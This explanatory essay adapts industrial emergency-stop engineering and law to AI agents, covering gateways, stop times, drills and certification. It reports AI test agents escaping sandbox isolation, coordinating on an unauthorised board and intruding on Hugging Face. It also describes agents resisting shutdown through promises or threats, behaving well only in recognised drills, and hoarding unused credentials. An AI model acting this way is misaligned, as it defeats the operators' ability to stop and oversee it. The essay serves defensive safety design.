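The last row is the agent equivalent of Triton, in which attackers targeted the controller that was supposed to stop the plant. An agent that maintains a company's network may need broad control over the network equipment, which can easily include the gateway that limits the agent. The company should keep that gateway under separate administrators, with passwords that no agent can reach. It can also copy the plants' key switch by requiring someone to be physically present before the gateway accepts new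 rules.

The people around the agent are harder to protect than its gateway. Thornley lists promises and threats among the ways an advanced agent might prevent a shutdown, and a gateway can't keep a clerk from believing them. A stop button she can press without giving a reason helps, because she doesn't have to refute the agent first. Whoever resets the stop should rely on the enforcement points' records, not the agent's account.

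An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying a stop from an impostor. Orseau and Armstrong don't want an agent to be interruptible "by anyone at any time", and they mention a digitally signed message as one way to trigger an interruption.

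## Whether one stop reaches every part in time

A signature lets agents reject stop messages from impostors, but a genuine message must still reach every agent and take effect in time. Machine designers can plan for both because a machine's layout is fixed and they know how fast its parts and the people near it can move. Critics of the industrial model doubt that an operator can know the layout or speed of a group of software agents.

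### Spans that grow during the work

The designer of a production cell can draw each stop button's span of control on a plan before anyone switches the machines on. The plan stays accurate because a conveyor can't connect itself to another conveyor.

An agent's span can change within a minute. Suppose a travel company's agent has to rebook passengers after an airline cancels its flights. It starts three sub-agents, one for each destination, and each of them starts three more to handle flights, hotels and refunds. The company now has 13 agents at work, but a list made that morning would include only the first. If each of the nine newest agents started three more, there would be 40. Some of them may also hand bookings to a hotel's own agent, which the travel company doesn't control.

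Defenders of the scheme can set a rule in advance for which agents the stop covers, instead of listing the agents. The credential issuer would give a sub-agent access only after recording which agent had started it. When someone pressed the stop, the issuer would follow these records down from the first agent and cut off all 13 agents. The operator could also limit the number of sub-agents per task. This stretches ISO's idea of a predetermined span, but pressing the button would have the same result as in a factory.

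Such records need a separate identity for every agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends this, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, and wants each agent's identity to be distinct from those of human users and to carry only the permissions its task requires. But the records show only the links that agents form through the issuer, so agents that find another way to communicate still look unrelated.

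### The agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

This happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. The research group Redwood Research investigated the incident with the AI testing organisation METR. Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the intrusion at Hugging Face. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

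Each sandbox would have looked like a separate span of control on a plan of the test. A stop that covered only one sandbox would have left about 1,199 agents running. Records of which agent had started which wouldn't have helped either, because the agents had found one another without permission.

By ISO's default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. A safer plan modeled on this would have one stop cover all agents on shared infrastructure until tests had shown that they couldn't communicate. In July, one press would then have halted the entire evaluation, including the roughly 500 agents that used the message board but took no part in the intrusion. That would be a small loss for a test but a much larger one for a company whose agents also answer customers.

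According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI, the company best placed to stop the agents at their source, didn't know they were involved for a week after the peak.

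A victim can stop an agent only on its own systems. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, in the Hugging Face incident and others, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Each organisation could have blocked the agents from its own systems, but the agents could still have tried to enter another organisation's.

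The models in the July test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, so the incident does not show how often ordinary agents work together. It does show that an operator cannot assume the span of control matches the intended design without checking it.

### An order that reached everyone

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped access for more people than the US government had ordered. The government told it to bar foreign nationals from two models, but Anthropic couldn't single them out, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The order came three days after one of the models, Claude Fable 5, was released publicly, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

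An enforcement point can separate users or agents only if its records distinguish them. If a stop order names a group that the receiver can't identify, the receiver has to halt everybody or nobody. A company whose agents all share one secret key faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

The scheme avoids this in ordinary use because its stop messages name agents and permissions that the receiver can already identify. But it wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because a government can define a group by nationality, location or profession, and no company can prepare for every category without collecting a great deal of personal information about its users. The June order also concerned who could use the models rather than what an agent was doing, so it is only indirect evidence about emergency stops.

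The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expanded a stop in stages. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the test's 122 runs. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments, then disabled access to the models for all users later the same day.

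That order kept the early disruption small, but it relied on staff to judge how far the problem extended. Under clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850, a person in an emergency shouldn't have to make that judgement. The production cell has one button on the robot's stand and another at the gate. In the same way, an operator of agents could provide one stop for a single test and another for everything that uses the model. Anyone unsure which agents were involved would press the wider stop.

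### Cutting agents off from their models

In interim advice published on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance, the NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an autonomous agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports that ending the agent's process may not be enough. The organisation may also need to quickly restrict network access and interrupt communications between its agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

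The last of these measures works because an agent's program repeatedly sends the model an account of the task so far and gets the next action back. Without a reply, the program has no new action to carry out. If all 40 of the travel company's agents use one model service, blocking that service stops all their new decisions at once. If an employee started another agent without telling anyone, the block also applies to it, provided it uses the same service through the company's network. A list of agents would miss it because nobody reported it.

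But a program can still finish the instructions it has already received, and the hotel's agent uses its own model. Some companies also run a model on their own computers. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restrictions combines a locally hosted model with no outside network access. A company at that level has no outside connection to cut, so it needs a switch between the agent's program and the local model.

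The block also cuts off other users of the same model, such as staff who translate letters with it. It therefore suits the outermost span of control, for emergencies in which nobody knows which agents are involved.

To help organisations in Hugging Face's position, the NCSC also encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up or by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A victim could then contact the operator, who could stop the agents at their source. The operator's network should add the identifying information, not the agent, because an agent that has exceeded its limits might leave it out. Even then, an agent that reached the internet by an unplanned route could be untraceable.

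### Waiting for someone to press

An emergency stop begins only when a person presses the button, however far the stop reaches. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and no one pressed the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

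Few stops could be easier to use, since the danger was visible, the button was close by, and nobody needed permission to press it. The passers-by may not have understood how serious the situation was, or may not have thought of the button.

Such inaction is unusual. Perez cites research on public conflicts in several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. Later in 2026, another person's clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station. WHDH (2026), a local broadcaster, reports that the person ahead pressed the emergency stop and the victim escaped with a hand injury. The two accidents may have differed in other ways, but a designer can't assume that someone will press the stop within a given time.

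Agents have even fewer passers-by, and the travel company's agents might work through the night with nobody watching. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people can supervise them, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. But the centre warned in earlier guidance that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

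### How far away a light curtain must stand

A person pressing a button is also too slow for many machine hazards, so designers use protective stops for those hazards. ISO 13855 sets the rule for placing the sensors that trigger these stops.

Many engineers know the rule as S = (K × T) + C. ISO published the current edition, the third, in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula:

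S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- **S** is the separation distance, the least distance allowed between the sensor and the danger. It can never be below 100 millimetres.
- **K** is the speed at which a person approaches, which is 2,000 millimetres per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for someone walking.
- **T** is the time from the sensor's reaction until the machine is safe. It includes the electronics, the machine's own stopping time and a tolerance.
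- **DDS** allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts. It replaces the older C, as Controls, Drives & Automation explains.
- **Z** covers other effects, such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with use.

Suppose the press in the production cell has a light curtain. The electronics take 73.5 milliseconds, as in ABB's example, the ram takes 150 to stop, and the designer adds a tolerance of 26.5, so T is 0.25 seconds. If DDS is 130 millimetres and Z is 20, then

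S = 2,000 × 0.25 + 130 + 20 = 650 mm

When the result is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may repeat the calculation at walking speed, as long as the new distance is at least 500:

S = 1,600 × 0.25 + 130 + 20 = 550 mm

The curtain must stand at least 55 centimetres from the ram. If worn brakes made the ram take another tenth of a second to stop, the minimum distance would grow by 16 centimetres.

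The new edition also covers machines that move towards people. A driverless vehicle moving at a steady 1 metre per second travels 250 millimetres in the same quarter of a second, so the designer adds this distance, adjusted for acceleration and braking.

The calculation depends on assumptions about how fast people approach. ISO describes these speeds as proven in practical experience, but they don't account for running, jumping or falling, so someone who ran at the press could reach it before the ram stopped. The standard also covers only people aged 14 and over.

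### Counting actions after the signal

The same reasoning gives a limit for agents. Let r be the number of actions per second that all the agents in a span can start between them, and T the time from the stop signal until the last of them loses its access. Then

Actions after the signal ≤ r × T

The table applies this to a group of agents assumed to change five bookings per second in total. The times come from the scheme and from real arrangements elsewhere in 2026.

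| What ends the activity | Time | Most bookings changed after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The stop message arrives and the gateway acts | 2 seconds | 10 |
| The message gets lost and the permission lapses | 31 seconds | 155 |
| Staff use all the time that OpenAI's rule allows after an alert | 30 minutes | 9,000 |
| Staff take as long as AISI did to contain its incident | About 1 hour | About 18,000 |

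An agent category 1 stop adds closing calls to these figures, but those calls only finish or reverse bookings that the agents have already started.

The number of agents matters as much as the stop time. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 70 actions per second, or 2,170 in 31 seconds. A group can also grow before the stop reaches every agent. The gateway should therefore set one limit for the whole span, so that starting more sub-agents doesn't raise the total.

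The designer of an agent system can slow the agents by having a gateway delay their calls, which is an advantage over the designer of a press, who can't slow a worker's hand and has to shorten T or move the curtain back. If the travel company could tolerate 20 wrong bookings after a stop, and the longest stop time was 31 seconds, it would limit the whole group to one booking every 1.6 seconds. If permissions lasted 10 seconds instead of 30, the group could work almost three times as fast at the same risk.

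The limit counts actions, so it doesn't account for how much harm each one does. One call can delete a folder with 10,000 files, and four payments of €50,000 cost more than a hundred of €50. For such work the gateway has to count files or euros instead of calls. It can also set different limits for different work, such as five searches per second but one refund every ten seconds. ISO 13855 has a similar method called speed and separation control, in which a machine can slow down or change course as a person comes closer.

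### Automatic trips

All these figures measure time from the stop signal, but most of the damage may happen before it. At the wholesaler, nearly 120 payments went out, one every ten seconds, before a clerk noticed after almost 20 minutes. With the scheme's longest stop time of 31 seconds, at most four more would have followed. A faster alarm would therefore have prevented almost all of the loss, far more than a faster stop could have.

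Defenders of the industrial model therefore want agents to have automatic safeguards, like the light curtains on machines, as well as manual stop buttons. A payment gateway that rejected repeat payments of the same invoice would have blocked the first duplicate without waiting for the clerk. But someone has to think of each such rule in advance, and nobody can foresee every way an agent might go wrong.

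Operators need less foresight to set more general triggers. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends that gateways check for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals of permission, IT Brew reports. These checks might have missed the wholesaler's agent, which made ordinary payments at a steady pace. The 700 agents at Hugging Face also joined gradually, according to Forlini, so an alarm set for a sudden jump could have missed them. A fixed limit is better at catching gradual growth. An operator might allow no more than ten agents to contact the same outside organisation in an hour.

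A ceiling set too low would cause nuisance trips, as on machines. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, says more research is needed to prove that supposedly low-risk automatic defences are low risk. He was speaking of cyber defence in general, but an automatic stop can also do harm if it interrupts the transfer of a hospital's records between two databases. An automatic stop is reasonable where the operator has declared a safe state and tested it. Elsewhere, the gateway might slow the agent down and alert a person.

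If an operator declares what each stop covers, sets permissions to expire and uses automatic shutoffs, it can calculate the worst-case stopping time for every agent whose access it controls. For other agents, the calculation depends on other companies, and the travel company and the hotel may disagree over who is allowed to press the stop.

An operator can check its figures with what Homeland Security Newswire calls a stand-down drill, which tests whether agents lose their access and cease all activity when told to stop. The drill has to run while the agents are working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. The travel company could run its booking agents on a copy of its systems, let them start their sub-agents, then press the stop and record every call that still gets through. A call after 31 seconds would mean that the declared stop time was too short or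 the span had missed an agent.

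## Whether anyone could certify the scheme

A successful drill shows that one company's stop worked on one day. An industrial safety controller comes with broader assurance, because an outside body has assessed it for long-term use in plants the assessor will never visit. Whether a gateway for software agents could earn a similar certificate depends on what the certificate claims, and the law and the market would determine whether anyone paid for one.

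### What an industrial certificate asserts

A certificate under IEC 61508 relies on different evidence for hardware and software. Hardware parts break at random, so engineers can use test data and records of parts in use to estimate how often this happens. They set a limit on dangerous failures, which would leave a machine running when it should stop.

The standard expresses this limit in two ways. For safety functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, it limits dangerous failures per hour. For functions needed once a year or less, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, it limits the chance that the function fails when needed.

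| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

The upper limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which Walter translates into at most one every 1,000 years. The target for PROFIsafe messages is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 1% of that limit.

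Software doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so IEC 61508 specifies how developers must work instead of setting a failure rate for software. They have to write down the requirements, review the code, test it against each requirement and control every later change, with stricter methods at higher levels. A SIL 3 certificate for a controller therefore means that its hardware meets a numerical target and that its developers followed the process for that level. A separate test, like the one for PROFIsafe, covers the interface with other makers' products.

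The manufacturer remains responsible for a machine even after an assessor such as TÜV has examined it. In the European Union, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the machine complies with the law and attaches the CE mark. A company that links several machines into one production cell counts as the manufacturer of the cell and has to assess the whole cell. If the cell's emergency stop leaves out a conveyor, that company is responsible, not the makers of the individual machines.

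### A certificate for the gateway

An assessor could put an enforcement point through much of this process without knowing anything about the AI model. A gateway is an ordinary program with a narrow job, and an assessor can read its code and the developers' records. The assessor can also cut the gateway's connection to the control service, set its clock wrong, flood it with calls or freeze one of its processes, and check that no call gets through without a permission.

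A certificate might state that a particular version of the gateway refuses all calls within one second of a permission's expiry, provided the agents have no other route to their tools. The gateway's maker can't guarantee that they have none, because it doesn't know whether an employee has given an agent a second password. Whoever connects the agents would have to assess the complete span of control, as the builder of a production cell does.

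Updates are a bigger problem for gateways than for factory equipment. Walter lists availability for 10, 20 or 30 years among the requirements for industrial controllers. A gateway's supplier may have to fix a security hole within days, and the assessor will not have approved the changed program. The supplier could put the code that refuses calls in a small component that rarely changes, and keep the dashboards and reports outside it.

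The gateway also usually runs on a cloud company's servers, and its supplier may have no failure data for them. The dangerous failure is a gateway that keeps passing calls after the permission has lapsed. A second enforcement point, such as a payment service that checks permissions itself, guards against this. A server crash is not dangerous in this sense, because it also stops the agents' calls.

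Nobody could certify in the same way that the model will stop when told to. A relay has a meaningful failure rate because its next thousand operations will resemble the last thousand. An agent's next task may be unlike any before it, and the developer may replace the model overnight. A model that stopped at every request while booking flights might not stop while repairing a server, or after reading hostile text on a web page. Measuring how often models stop can help a company choose between them, but it can't support a certificate that must stay valid across updates and tasks. An assessor could therefore certify an agent category 1 stop only if a fixed program makes the closing calls.

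### Standards for AI and functional safety

The international standards bodies already separate these two cases. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that forms part of a safety function, such as a camera system that uses AI to detect a hand near a press. It separately covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a light curtain around an AI-guided robot. A gateway around a software agent belongs in the second category.

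A technical report contains no requirements, so an assessor can't certify a product against it. A follow-up series, TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements. ISO/IEC registered its first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC says the second part gives guidance on the same two cases, and BSI adds that it covers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The third part contains worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026.

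Even a finished series would cover only some of the harm that agents do. IEC 61508 addresses injury to people and damage to property or the environment. An agent that pays the same invoice 200 times causes no harm in this sense, so an assessor could still use the standard's methods, but a certificate for the payment gateway would need a wider definition of harm.

### What a stand-down drill can prove

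Homeland Security Newswire recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until a stand-down drill has shown that the agents obey an order to stop. The travel company's drill recorded only the calls that got through after the stop. For the agent scheme, the testers should also note:

- any attempt to use another password or restart a program
- what happens to work that the agents have handed to other companies
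- whether the agents stay stopped until a person resets them

In some runs, the testers should deliberately block the stop message so that the agents can lose access only when their permission expires. The opinion column in Gulf News proposes also testing whether staff can identify a problem, contain it and restore services safely.

The number of drills determines how strong a claim they support. If each drill has a chance p of failing, the chance of n clean drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

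(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The same rule gave the figure of 180 trials for the hospital's half-second fault. Thirty drills without a failure support a claim of less than 1 failure in 10, which is the weakest SIL 1 claim on the "when needed" scale. A claim of less than 1 in 1,000, the threshold for SIL 3, requires about 3,000 drills without a failure. If one drill fails, the number required rises to about 4,700.

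Software is easier to test repeatedly than a press, whose brakes would wear out over 3,000 emergency stops. Running 3,000 five-minute drills would take ten and a half days on one copy of the systems, or less than a day on eleven.

Testing alone cannot establish a rating on the hourly scale. To support the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a gateway would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. A thousand gateways running side by side would still need more than three years, with no updates during that time. Industrial assessors therefore calculate hardware failure rates from the parts and inspect the development process for software.

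The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Repeating one booking task 3,000 times shows little about other tasks. The problem is worse if agents can recognise a drill. If they recognise 99% of the drills and behave perfectly in those, only 30 of the 3,000 show what they would do in a real emergency, and 30 drills without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 in 10.

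An agent's ability to recognize a drill doesn't affect the gateway, a fixed program that receives the same stop message in a drill as in an emergency. But it does affect a test of the whole span. An agent that knows about a forgotten password might leave it unused during the drill and try it later. Testers can search for such passwords directly, and they can instruct some agents to escape by any route they find. Neither method relies on the ordinary agents behaving as they would outside a drill.

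### Seven laws with a binding stop

Few companies would pay for all this testing voluntarily. *The Law of Stop* covers forty instruments, and the table lists the seven that are laws with a binding stop requirement. Only the first three provide a way to stop a running system.

| Law | Who acts | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Person overseeing the system; company using it | When they judge it necessary; when the system may present a risk | A high-risk system |
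| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency, by a request to the company | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | A system or service |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developer or provider; state agencies | Serious incident | A system |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Science minister | After an investigation finds a violation | The violation, which may mean the service |
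| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Provider; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct it | Content or a service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Provider; regulators | Major security threat; refusal to correct a violation | A service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider | A customer disables the labelling of AI content | That customer's licence, within 96 hours |

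Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. Under Korea's older act, an agency could require a company to activate an emergency shutdown it never had to build, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build one.

The other 33 instruments either don't mention stopping or aren't binding. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems, but it is voluntary. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends independent auditors but doesn't mention halting a system. Microsoft's internal standard comes closer to the agent scheme. It requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint,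 which is much like a declared maximum stop time.

### The European rules

The provider must build in the "stop" button that Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires. The company using the system assigns people to oversee it, and they may press the button, but no public authority can. Before sale, the provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, which at least resembles the assessment of a machine.

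This duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. It would not normally cover a purchasing agent at a school. The duty is also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

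The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the harmonised standards were late. These are European standards that translate the law into technical requirements, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. They matter for the stop button because the Act doesn't define the "safe state" that the button must produce. If the standards don't define it either, two suppliers could both claim compliance even if one cuts off an agent in the middle of a task and the other closes the task before stopping the agent.

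The Act also handles combinations differently from machinery law. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, becomes the provider. The original developer must then give that company information and "reasonably expected technical access", but may still be the one running the model. As Perez points out, the duty can pass to the company less able to stop the system. By contrast, the builder of a production cell can at least install a new stop circuit.

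If a system breaks the rules, a national authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, and a recall can include disabling a system in use. The authority can give the company up to 15 working days to comply, so this power is useful against a defective product but far too slow to serve as an emergency stop.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027, is stricter. It requires an emergency stop on most machines and an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change over time. But its definition of machinery depends on moving parts. It therefore covers an agent that controls the robot in the production cell, because the robot is machinery, but not the wholesaler's payment agent.

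### Bills in the United States

The US Congress has not passed a law requiring AI systems to have a stop. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

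The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order any of these steps. The company would then have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and the order would stay in force during an appeal.

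The confirmation and the audit serve the same purpose as the acknowledgements in the agent scheme. But the bill requires an audit only after an emergency order, whereas an assessor examines a machine's safety controller before anyone relies on it. The binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, while the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to comply before they had a standard to follow.

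The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The department might therefore have lacked the power to act in the case that made the bill urgent. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse.

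Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, which required every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His question shows why a law needs to define its scope and why a stop for a medical service needs a declared safe state. According to ITPro, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

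The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, is closer to the agent scheme because it deals with agents inside ordinary organisations. CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* says it would require NIST to develop national standards for controlling agents. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* adds that the standards would cover finding agents on a network, and verifying and monitoring them. Gottheimer compares this to giving every agent a driver's licence, so that an organisation can see who built it and cut off its access. Such an inventory would help with unreported agents, which no span of control can include. However, NIST's standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

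Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines independent audits with a power to halt. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill targets developers of the largest models, not the companies that connect agents to payment systems.

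California may add its own rules. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2026 executive order asks experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Gulf News. The recommendations will not be binding until the state acts on them. The request for independent checks is unusual, since most of the federal proposals concentrate on having a switch.

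Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's plans for AI are still unclear and that states may move faster.

### Why machine makers accepted common rules

Machine makers had strong reasons to agree. They can't sell a machine in the European Union without declaring that it meets the law, and the easiest way to show this is usually to follow a harmonised standard. An injured worker is also easy to identify, and in Germany the accident insurers who pay for the injury also write safety guidance. Safety fieldbuses had a commercial benefit too, because they replaced a great deal of wiring.

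Suppliers of agents face less pressure. A company can sell a purchasing agent without an outside assessment, and the harm may fall on someone who never bought it, as it did on Hugging Face. A supplier may also prefer a stop that works best with its own products, since a common stop message would help customers switch.

Liability could change this. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by agents sue the operators and developers. A company facing such claims would have a reason to buy a certified gateway, especially if it lowered the company's insurance premium. But the bills deal with hacking, so they would do little for a customer whose agent ordered too many laptops.

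Buyers can act without waiting for a law. Homeland Security Newswire argues that defence buyers can ask whether today's agents can be stopped under pressure before the debate over long-term AI risks is settled. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a kill switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of suppliers' claims. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells security software, but the same shift happened when machine builders began to rely on certificates.

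A contract would also have to specify who may press the stop button when an agent is built into another company's software. IT Brew asks whether it should be the software's supplier or the customer's head of IT. Under the agent scheme, either could, each for its own span of control. If a bank, a hospital group and a defence ministry all wrote the same stop times, drills and reset rules into their contracts, a supplier could build and certify one gateway for all three.
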